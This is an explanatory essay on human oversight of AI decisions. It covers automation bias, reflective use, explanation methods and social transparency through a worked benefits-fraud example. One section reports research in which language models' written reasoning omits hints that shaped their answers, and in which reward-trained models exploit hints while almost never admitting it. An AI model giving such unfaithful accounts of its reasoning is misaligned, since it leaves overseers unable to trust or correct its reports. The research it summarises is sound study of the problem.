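# Deciding with AI tools: reflective use, transparency and human reliance on recommendations

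## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop and to use an AI tool reflectively?

A human in the loop is a person who must take part in an automated system's decision, for example by approving or overturning each recommendation before it takes effect. Doctors do this with diagnostic software, and military officers with automated weapons. Lawmakers favour the arrangement, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person is there to catch the machine's errors, but can do so only if they are able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one and take the trouble to check.

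Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office reviews claims that a computer program has flagged as possible fraud. The program gives every claim a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score 0.6 or more. The caseworker must confirm or overturn the flag on a claim that scored 0.82. If she confirms it, the office stops the claimant's payments and opens an investigation. If she overturns it, the payments continue and the claimant never hears about the flag.

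### Where the phrase comes from

The term "loop" comes from engineering. In a control loop, sensors measure what a machine is doing, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a correction goes back to the machine. A thermostat does this without human help. In *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NASA, Pedelty (1965) divided control systems into those that ran by themselves and those with a human in the loop, and treated the human as a component that had not yet been replaced. Pedelty described how engineers got a system working with a person in it, worked out what the person did, and designed machinery to copy it. If the copy was precise and reliable enough, they could remove the person.

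In the cockpit, the human gradually changed from a component of the control loop into its overseer. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967) recounts that early pilots had to keep the aircraft stable themselves. Autopilots took over that work, and the pilot became a "systems manager" with the authority to interrupt the automatic controls. But Smith noted that a pilot can take over a loop only if he is already monitoring it actively. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens, and skills decay without practice. Worse, the operator has to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator.

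Debates about robotic weapons gave the phrase "in the loop" a moral and legal meaning. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined a weapon with a human in the loop as one that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The person's job is to authorise or refuse an attack. The report also quoted a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who thought fully autonomous weapons could be acceptable but warned that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

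In machine learning, the human in the loop is closer to a teacher. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the examples of workers who label training data and people who help improve a spam filter by marking emails as spam. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the whole vocabulary, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept that such learning can form a real loop, since a person's feedback returns to the system and changes it. But they add that learning loops were not designed to provide oversight. A company could truthfully claim to have humans in the loop when those humans only label data.

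Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the aviation, weapons and machine-learning meanings of "in the loop" now all apply to the user of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps with little direction between them. The user has to prevent accidents and authorise consequential actions, and the developer may also train the next model on what the user did. The caseworker could end up in the same position. If her office retrains the fraud program on her decisions, a flag she confirmed without reading the file is recorded in the training data as correct.

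### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system acts only with her approval, and on the loop when it acts by itself but she can step in. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval suits discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to evaluate each proposal. A person on the loop gets status updates and offers guidance. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive called weapons with a person on the loop "human-supervised", as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted.

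Programmers have since borrowed the terms for coding agents. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops for running these agents. It found that 36 per cent of the loops included a human approval step, mostly where an action was destructive, cost money, affected live systems or reached the outside world.

The benefits office could move its caseworker from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by changing one rule, so that payments stopped automatically seven days after a flag unless she objected. She would have the same screen and the same powers, but the office would no longer need her explicit approval to stop a payment.

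In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against the terminology, uses adaptive cruise control to show that the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop depends on where one draws the loop. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only the control of speed and distance. The fraud program has the same ambiguity, with more at stake. The caseworker is in the loop for every claim that scores 0.6 or above, but claims below 0.6 never reach her. No human is in the loop for a real fraud that scores 0.55, yet the office could still truthfully say that its system has a human in the loop.

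DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for how much involvement counts. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor for decision systems, because information flows into a decision and need not flow back to its source. They are probably right that the word "loop" explains little here. But we can still ask the narrower question of whether a particular decision can take effect without a particular person's approval. That question has a definite answer, though the answer doesn't show how carefully the person looked.

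### The judge and the adviser

Most experiments on how carefully people look reduce the situation to a judge, the person who makes the decision, and an adviser, the system. In the basic arrangement, the judge examines a case and records a first answer, then receives the recommendation and gives a final answer. The caseworker would read the claim, write down "no fraud", see the 0.82 and decide whether to change her mind. Researchers can compare her two answers to see the effect of the advice. If she had already written "fraud", they could not tell from her agreement with the program whether it had influenced her.

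In a common variant, the advice comes before the case or together with it, and the judge answers only once. This is closer to what the caseworker sees on screen. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Without a first answer to compare against, researchers have to compare people who saw the advice with people who did not, or slip in recommendations that they know to be wrong.

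*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) points out that more than one person usually deals with a consequential AI system. Colleagues and managers have a stake in the decision, and an organisation's culture affects whether anyone feels able to act on a recommendation. A technical system, together with the people, rules, incentives and records through which an organisation builds and uses it, is called a socio-technical system. *Towards Reflective AI* (Novak, Drenska and colleagues, 2021) argues that many of the problems people blame on AI come from the non-technical parts of this system, and that better technology alone will not remove them.

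Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, lists the human choices behind any decision-support system: which decisions to support, how to produce the output, and how to use the result. In the benefits office, somebody decided to look for overpaid claimants and not underpaid ones, chose the payroll records as a data source, and picked the value 0.6.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, namely acting on the system's advice. The two often get mixed up in ordinary speech, but they can come apart. A caseworker with forty files left at four o'clock may tell a survey that she thinks little of the fraud score and still confirm every flag. Her colleague may think highly of it and check each one anyway. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice; following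 wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. (Measuring any of this takes some care.)

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It describes how someone reached a decision, whereas overreliance describes a decision that went wrong. If the caseworker confirms the 0.82 without opening the file and the claimant did commit fraud, she has shown automation bias but made no error. The AI Act, as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025), blurs this distinction by defining automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The distinction matters because an office with an accurate program can go for months without noticing that its reviewers have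 stopped checking the evidence.

### The reflective stance

The usual remedy is for people to use such tools reflectively. The philosopher John Dewey, in a 1933 definition that Fischer and colleagues take up, described reflection as "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief or supposed piece of knowledge, in light of its grounds and the conclusions it leads to. A fraud score fits this definition quite well. It is a supposed piece of knowledge, its grounds are the data and calculation behind it, and the conclusion it leads to is that a family's money stops on Friday.

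In his 1983 work on how professionals think, Donald Schön distinguished reflection-in-action, which happens during the work, while it can still change the outcome, from reflection-on-action, which happens afterwards. Fischer and colleagues concentrate on the first, and give the example of a physician who has seen similar patients all day and might jump to the same diagnosis for the next one. The caseworker reflects in action if she stops to think before she presses a button, and on action if she reviews on Friday afternoon how she handled the week's flags.

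Ehsan and Riedl describe reflection as bringing unconscious values and practices to awareness so that people can act on them. They compare it to looking at a lens as well as through it. They were writing chiefly for designers of AI explanations, as part of a programme for reflective, socio-technical design, but the idea also applies to users. A caseworker who reflects in this way might discover that she finds irregular earnings suspicious in themselves, or that she feels she must justify overturning a flag to someone but not confirming one.

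A person who uses an AI tool reflectively treats its output as a claim to be examined, and also examines their own reasons for accepting or rejecting it. This definition combines Dewey's grounds with Ehsan and Riedl's lens. Reflection in this sense does not guarantee a better decision. Fischer and colleagues cite medical studies in which reflection improved diagnostic accuracy, but they had not yet tested whether their own questions help people who work with a decision-support system.

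A person using an AI tool reflectively can question a single recommendation, such as whether a particular man is committing fraud. They can also question the system and its purposes, including what the data leave out, who set the threshold, and whether the office should be scoring people for fraud at all. A caseworker can check every file carefully for a year and never notice that the system mostly flags people with irregular hours, because the pattern isn't visible in any single file. She would need to compare cases and have someone to report the pattern to.

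A reflective user will often end up accepting an AI tool's advice, and Ehsan and Riedl hold that scepticism and trust go hand in hand. A caseworker who overturns every flag because she dislikes computers is no more reflective than one who confirms them all, though their mistakes are opposite. A slow decision can also be unreflective, because someone can spend ten minutes searching a file for details that fit a conclusion she took from the score in the first second.

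Routine double-checking may look the same as reflective use to an observer. Bainbridge mentions that plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, and that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues report something similar among experienced programmers who oversee coding agents and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Such checks catch many errors, but somebody decided in advance what each one would test, and a reflective user can also ask whether that was the right thing to test.

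### Two ways to handle a score of 0.82

The claim with the 0.82 comes from a man who works part-time in a warehouse. He declared earnings of £900 for March, but the payroll record shows £1,800.

A caseworker who uses the tool unreflectively spends about a minute on the case. She sees a score far above 0.6, opens the file, finds that the man earned twice what he declared, and confirms. She did check, and the mismatch is real, but she looked only for evidence that supported the score and stopped once she found it.

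If she handles the same file reflectively, she asks what else could produce those figures. The payroll record lists two payments of £900, four weeks apart. Someone paid every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so one month contains two of them, and this man may have declared his usual pay. The office may have to correct his benefit for March, but there is little sign of fraud in the file. She also notices that she wanted to confirm the flag. Confirming takes one click, overturning means writing a paragraph of justification, and last month her supervisor criticised her for missing a case. She doesn't treat the 0.82 as a probability, because she doesn't know whether it means that 82 in 100 such claims turn out to be fraudulent or only that this claim ranks high on some scale.

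She might still confirm the flag if the file also showed a second employer the man had never mentioned, but it doesn't, so she overturns the flag. Then she remembers two other claimants on four-weekly pay whose flags she confirmed earlier in the month. She reopens both files and writes to the team that runs the program to ask whether it can distinguish a second payday from a second job.

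## How does a user come to understand why a system reached its conclusion?

Most people who use an AI system cannot look inside it, so they work out how it behaves from what they see of it. Researchers call this working idea of how a system behaves, including when it succeeds and when it fails, a mental model. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, a review that drew on 222 papers, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) treat mental models as subjective interpretations that each person builds from earlier experiences and assumptions. Two caseworkers who use the same fraud-detection program can therefore have quite different ideas of how it works.

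### Building a mental model

The caseworker starts with the system's outputs, and after some weeks of flags she notices that people who have moved house many times tend to score high. She learns more from errors. When the system wrongly flagged the man with two paydays in March, she saw that an ordinary pay pattern can raise a score, which she could not have learned from a hundred correct flags. If the office provides explanations, they can then refine what she has learned, as Liao and Varshney (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*.

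She sees only flagged claims, though, so she doesn't know what the program misses. When she overturns a flag, nobody investigates the claimant, so she rarely finds out whether she was right.

People also overrate how well they understand things. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals or procedures such as cooking pasta.

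Part of the trouble may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with understanding its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker probably wants to connect a phone, not learn about radio waves. A caseworker who gets through forty flags a day knows how to use the program, and she may mistake that for understanding how it produces them.

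Explanations can strengthen the illusion of understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source, and predicts that the problem will grow as outside information becomes easier to get. The caseworker could test herself by covering the score, predicting it from the file, and then looking. If her predictions are no better than guesses, she doesn't yet understand the program, even if it feels familiar.

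### Four ways to explain a score of 0.82

Suppose the fraud program works by addition. Every claim starts from a baseline of −2, and the program adds an amount for each feature that it treats as a sign of fraud. The warehouse worker has changed address three times (+1.5), has a payslip missing from his file (+1.2) and shows a change in income (+0.8), which is really his second payday. The total is

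−2 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.5

These amounts are log-odds. If a score is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The program converts a total back to a score by computing 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which gives 0.82 for a total of 1.5. Contributions add up on the log-odds scale but not on the score scale, so the same contribution can change the score by different amounts. The missing payslip raises this man's score from 0.57 to 0.82, whereas for a claimant with nothing else against him the same +1.2 would raise it from 0.12 to 0.31.

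| Change to the claim | Total | Score | Flagged at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Payslip on file | 0.3 | 0.57 | No |
| No change in income | 0.7 | 0.67 | Yes |
| No changes of address | 0.0 | 0.50 | No |

A list of **feature contributions** shows the caseworker that the man's house moves counted most and his income least. It doesn't show her why moving house should count at all, or whether his payslip is missing because he withheld it or because the post room lost it. When a program is too complex for the contributions to be read off directly, developers estimate them. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the program, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the credit among the features with a formula from cooperative game theory. Similar methods for images highlight the regions that mattered,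 but this can leave out nearly everything of interest. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a dog for which the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

A **counterfactual** explanation gives a change that would have produced a different result. Here it could be that the score would fall to 0.57, below the threshold, if the payslip were on file. This is useful because the caseworker can ask the man for the payslip. But the counterfactual only shows how the program scores a claim, not whether the claim is fraudulent. A dishonest claimant who sent in his payslip would get the same reduction. There is also usually more than one counterfactual, and somebody has to choose which to display. This man would also have avoided a flag if he had changed address less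 often, but he can't change his past moves.

The program could instead show **similar past cases**, such as five earlier claims with frequent moves and missing payslips, all of which turned out to be fraudulent. Caseworkers are used to comparing files, so this form comes naturally to them. But they don't see how the program measures similarity, or whether any of the five claimants was on four-weekly pay. The selection can also be one-sided. Liao and Varshney describe a version that justifies a prediction by retrieving similar cases with the same predicted outcome, and a caseworker who sees only those would miss a nearly identical claim that was honest.

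Finally, the program could give an **account in words**, such as "Frequent moves and no proof of income". Anyone can read this, but it leaves out the amounts, so the caseworker can't tell whether the case was flagged narrowly or by a wide margin. The words also might not come from the calculation.

Users need different explanations for different questions. Liao and Varshney report that interviews with 20 designers yielded more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems. A list of the features behind a result explains why the system produced it, while a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the result to be different. Users also ask how well the system performs and what data it learned from, which an explanation of a single score doesn't cover.

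### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the office adds a sentence to the caseworker's screen: "Declared earnings do not match the payroll record." The sentence is true, and she would find it convincing because she would look for a mismatch in earnings herself. But without the income change, the score would still have been 0.67 and the program would still have flagged the claim. The sentence is plausible (it sounds right to the reader) but not faithful (it doesn't match what produced the output), and she can't detect the difference by reading it more carefully.

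Rudin gives the example of programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both, an analyst could build a second model that reproduces the predictions fairly accurately from race, then present it as the explanation, even though the original program never performs that calculation. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, of depending on race.

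Some researchers have deliberately produced plausible accounts. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had 12 people think aloud as they played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog through traffic and across a river on floating logs. They collected 225 moves, each paired with the player's spoken reason. From these they built a grammar that could generate many more such sentences, and they trained a neural network to translate a game situation and a move into words. On three test maps, the network gave the right kind of reason 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 to 20 per cent for a baseline that always gave the most common kind.

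The team then asked 53 people to imagine sheltering in a dome while robots fetched their food. The participants watched videos of three robots that made identical moves. One gave reasons generated by the network, another only announced each move, and the third displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

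In a larger follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 explained moves from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it aloud. They then trained two versions of the network. One received only the seven-by-seven patch of squares around the frog, which is enough for a program to play well, and the other received the whole board. A group of 128 people rated the explanations from both versions above reasons picked at random but below the best human ones. When a separate group of 65 compared the two versions directly, 48 had more confidence in the agent that gave the whole-board explanations, and 15 had more confidence in the one that gave the narrower explanations.

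That preference is a bit worrying. Looking back on the project, Ehsan and Riedl write that they expected the whole-board version to include information that the game-playing algorithm does not use. So people preferred, by about three to one, the style that probably strayed further from the information such an algorithm uses. The moves in the follow-up also came from human players, so participants gained confidence in an "agent" that had not chosen any of the moves it was apparently explaining.

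The 2017 paper acknowledges that its accounts need not reflect the system's true decision process, and the 2019 paper uses "rationale" instead of "rationalization" partly because the latter suggests making excuses. Liao and Varshney think such translations could still give laypeople a sense of whether a prediction is valid. The Frogger studies don't support this, because they measured satisfaction and confidence and didn't require participants to tell good moves from bad ones.

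### Can users believe a language model's written reasoning?

Many language models now write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether that record is accurate, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought ought to mention it.

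*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) used six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that reasoning is faithful. When reward-based training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

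Those two models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of sycophancy hints, where the prompt suggests what answer someone would like. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

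Users may see less than the model wrote. Using a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their thinking text but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap, which matters because ordinary users mostly read the answer.

Suppose the benefits office adds a language model that reads each file and drafts a recommendation. In one file, a colleague has typed "looks like fraud to me". The model might base its recommendation on that note but justify it with three paragraphs about payslips. The caseworker would then mistake the recommendation for an opinion independent of her colleague's.

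*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. It also warns that searching for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This seems right up to a point, since an account can leave out one cause and still describe others accurately. But for someone deciding whether to stop a family's payments, the omitted cause may be the one that mattered.

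More recent work compares a model's written reasoning with what happens inside the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a second language model that read the entire chain of thought. In October, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, turned the internal computation at each written word into a readable account, which they used to train a detector of unfaithful reasoning.

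A caseworker has no such instruments, but she can still check whether the facts in the written reasoning are in the file and whether the conclusion follows from them. These checks are worth doing whether or not the reasoning faithfully describes how the system reached its recommendation, but she can't take the reasoning as proof that nothing else influenced it.

### How radiologists probe advice without reasons

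Some professionals get no explanation at all. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The researchers watched them work for more than 500 hours over ten months and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the result of an AI tool, which mostly disagreed with them. The tools marked a spot or gave a number without explaining why.

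The lung specialists investigated the disagreements by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and checking older images to see whether anything had grown. One doctor, faced with three marks he had not made, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such work "AI interrogation practices".

In breast imaging, the doctors saw over 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. The specialists who estimated children's bone age had more straightforward cases but less to go on, a single X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images. When the tool returned a figure like 11 years 8 months, they looked at the same X-ray again and mostly stayed with their first view. (The tool's developers could have supplied maps of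 which bones had influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.)

The lung specialists never learned why the tool had marked a spot, but they found out whether it was a nodule, which was what they needed to know. The caseworker can do something similar by opening the payroll record or ringing the employer. But this takes time and another source of evidence. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed in both, and in whether the tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty.

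The study doesn't establish that the lung specialists made better diagnoses, because the researchers lacked the patients' long-term outcomes. The breast specialists may have been right to ignore a tool that flagged so much harmless tissue. Explanations would not necessarily have led them to engage with the tool. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed the literature and found that experts often consider explanations frustrating and unhelpful, and so do not engage with them.

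### Does the user need to know the mechanism?

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and instead build interpretable ones, whose workings a person can follow. An explanation of an opaque model is itself a model, and it must sometimes differ from the original, because otherwise it could replace it. If the explanations are right 90 per cent of the time, the user doesn't know which 10 per cent are wrong. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. Three short rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those inputs, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A judge who could read COMPAS's rules would also notice that it doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime.

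This argument is hard to dispute for a fraud program that adds up a few features, because the office could show the calculation on the caseworker's screen. The best objection is that the argument covers only part of what people now use AI for. It is strongest for data in tables, and no interpretable model can read a claimant's letter nearly as well as a language model. Rudin allowed in 2018 that some high-stakes applications might require a black box, but had not yet come across such an application.

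The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems with an analogy from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it was effective. On this view, a diagnostic system needs careful testing more than it needs an explanation. The analogy is good, but aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a program that did well in one place can do badly in another where the patients or the record-keeping differ. A user who knows nothing about how the program works will find this hard to predict.

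Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the appeal to reliability into a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this comes from tests against known answers, checks that results are not artefacts of the model, the record of past implementations and expert judgement. They argue that transparency alone can't justify believing a result, because the tool that explains a black box is opaque too and would need its own explanation. This objection holds against add-on explanations but not against Rudin's proposal, because an interpretable model doesn't need a second model to explain it.

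Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms to avoid side effects, and both can say they are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between justified belief and justified action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. *Critical Engagement* (2025) objects, from the practitioner's perspective, that doctors need to understand how a model reached its advice to decide whether to keep or change their own judgement.

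The practitioner's objection seems stronger here, because reliability is an average. Suppose that 90 of every 100 flags are correct and that most of the ten mistakes involve people on four-weekly pay. The caseworker would be justified in believing a typical flag. But the 90 per cent figure is almost useless for judging the warehouse worker's file, and it would help the caseworker much more to know that a doubled monthly income raises the score.

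Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's opacity, often limits our understanding. Doctors can learn something from an opaque classifier of skin lesions because independent research ties the look of a lesion to disease. By the same reasoning, a transparent model can still leave its users without understanding. The caseworker can see every term in −2 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 and still not know whether moving house three times has anything to do with fraud, or just with renting.

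The difficulty for Sullivan is that people have to know roughly what a model responds to before they can look for that evidence. A skin classifier might be reacting to the rulers that doctors lay beside suspicious moles, in which case research on lesions would be irrelevant. The benefits office at least knows that its program counts changes of address. To find out whether it should, the office would have to investigate a sample of claimants who move often and a sample who don't, including people the program never flagged, and compare what share of each group had committed fraud.

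## What must users see beyond the model in order to question it?

The caseworker can see how the program arrived at the warehouse worker's score, but three facts about her office would change how she reads it. The scanner in the post room loses one in five payslips that claimants send in. A manager chose the threshold of 0.6 because it produces enough flags to fill the investigators' week. Her colleagues overturned 14 of the last 20 flags in which a missing payslip had pushed the score over the threshold, as it did in this man's case. Even a faithful explanation of the model would leave these facts out, because they are not in the model.

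Transparency is the availability of information that a given person can use to understand, question or change what a system does. By this definition, the program is fairly transparent to the caseworker, but the office around it is not.

### Why seeing inside a system is not enough

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt two assumptions that people who want to open the "black box" tend to make, that anyone who can see how a system works can judge it and that anyone who can judge it can get it changed. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal, some of which concern understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the software could not say precisely where the fault lay. A published algorithm also goes out of date as the system learns from new data. And an organisation can answer a demand for records by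 printing out everything it has, which hides the incriminating page among hundreds of reams of paper.

Disclosure also does little if the people responsible feel no shame and nobody has the authority to stop them, and it can leave the public more cynical than before. The ideal of transparency leaves individuals to find the information and decide what it means. *Transparent to whom* similarly argues that without a critical audience, nobody can hold an algorithm accountable.

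Ananny and Crawford prefer looking across a system, at how code, data, people and institutional rules work together, to looking inside it. They accept that access to the code may still be necessary. The scanner example shows why the caseworker needs both views. Suppose the developers built the program while the scanner still worked, when payslips were missing from 27 per cent of fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of honest ones. The odds of a missing payslip were 27/73 for fraudulent claims and 10/90 for honest ones. The first figure is 3.3 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 3.3 is 1.2, the amount the program adds.

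Now the scanner loses a fifth of the payslips that arrive, whoever sent them. Payslips are missing from about 42 per cent of fraudulent claims and 28 per cent of honest ones, the ratio of the odds falls to 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.6. A missing payslip is now worth half of what the program adds for it. If the program took this into account, the man would score about 0.71 instead of 0.82. (This treats the payslip as independent of the other signs of fraud.)

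He would still get a flag, but the caseworker would have a good reason to ask him for another copy of the payslip, which would take him below the threshold. She needed the list of contributions to know that the payslip mattered, but she also had to know about the scanner to see that the list overstated its effect.

### Agre's method and the neglected parts of explanation

Ehsan and Riedl think that research on explanation has neglected the people around the model because of an assumption that researchers rarely examine, namely that explainability is a property of the model. To question it, they borrow a method called critical technical practice from the AI researcher Phil Agre, who described it in a 1997 book. The method has four steps:

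1. Identify the core metaphors and assumptions of a field.
2. Notice what people overlook when they work within those assumptions.
3. Bring the overlooked things to the centre of attention.
4. Build technology that embodies them.

Agre applied this to the AI of his time. The field concentrated on abstract models of thought, and he drew attention to how an agent with a body acts in a particular situation. Ehsan and Riedl apply it to explanation, and ask whether the "ability" in explainability might lie partly in the person who interprets the model.

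Ehsan and Riedl also question the assumption that an explanation is good if it gets the user to accept the output. Their example is a hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists look at cases. A bad ordering could delay a report or leave an emergency trauma patient waiting. Since the system will sometimes be wrong, the designers could try to prompt reasonable scepticism and give radiologists a way to voice disagreement. They leave open how anyone would evaluate an explanation designed for this purpose, which is a serious gap because reflection is much harder to count than acceptance.

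People in the benefits office assume that the claimant's score is what needs explaining, so they overlook the post room and the investigators' timetable. For Agre's fourth step, the office could add a line to the screen showing whether the post room logged a letter from the claimant that never reached the file. The method is good at prompting such ideas, but an office has many neglected details, and Agre's steps don't identify which ones affect decisions. People who handle the claims are more likely to know, which is one reason Ehsan and Riedl want users to take part in design.

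### Showing what colleagues did with earlier recommendations

What other people did with similar advice is a neglected source of information. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems show who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why, which they call social transparency. These four elements came out of workshops where 21 people from eight technology companies sketched what they would want to know about other users of a system.

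The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems. Eight worked in sales, and most of the others in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each participant played a salesperson pricing software for a client. They first saw the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, named their own price, and rated their confidence out of 10. The interviewer next revealed how many colleagues had received the recommendation and how many had sold at that price. Participants then saw three earlier decisions, each with the colleague's name and job title, the date, the result and a comment. In one of them, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer.

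After seeing all this, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Some participants said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more. They said they had gained informal knowledge of the job, such as a particular client's quirks, which the paper calls "crew knowledge". Of the four elements, participants ranked what had happened and why well above who and when.

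These figures don't show that the participants chose better prices. The scenario had no correct price, the study had no comparison group, and Ehsan and colleagues state that they did not design it to measure effects. The prices also became much more alike, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80, perhaps because everyone learned the same useful facts, or because everyone copied the director. The interviews support both explanations. One participant compared the client's circumstances with those of earlier customers and concluded that this client could pay more, while another took the director's discount as permission to offer one.

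The caseworker could follow the herd in the same way. If she sees "14 of 20 overturned" before she opens the file, she may overturn the flag without reading the file, relying on the tally as she might have relied on the flag. Her colleagues may have done this too. If three of them investigated and eleven followed, the 14 decisions contain much less information than 14 independent ones would. The comments are more useful than the tally, because a comment like "Rang the claimant, who had posted it on the 3rd" gives her something to check and a method to copy.

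The salespeople's records also showed whether the customer bought, whereas her office doesn't follow up overturned flags. The 14 decisions would therefore show her only what her colleagues believed.

Social transparency might still help someone disagree with a system. Participants said that rejecting an AI recommendation often meant extra reports and a manual review. A security analyst said that knowing a colleague had done something similar "distributes the risk". The caseworker is also under pressure to confirm flags, so a record of colleagues' decisions in similar cases might make her more willing to act on what she finds in the file. But it would make her equally willing to follow colleagues who were wrong.

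An office could introduce all this without changing the program. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), which restates the idea for large language models, points out that social transparency works whether or not the model is a black box. A benefits office that bought a closed commercial product could still record what its staff did with each flag.

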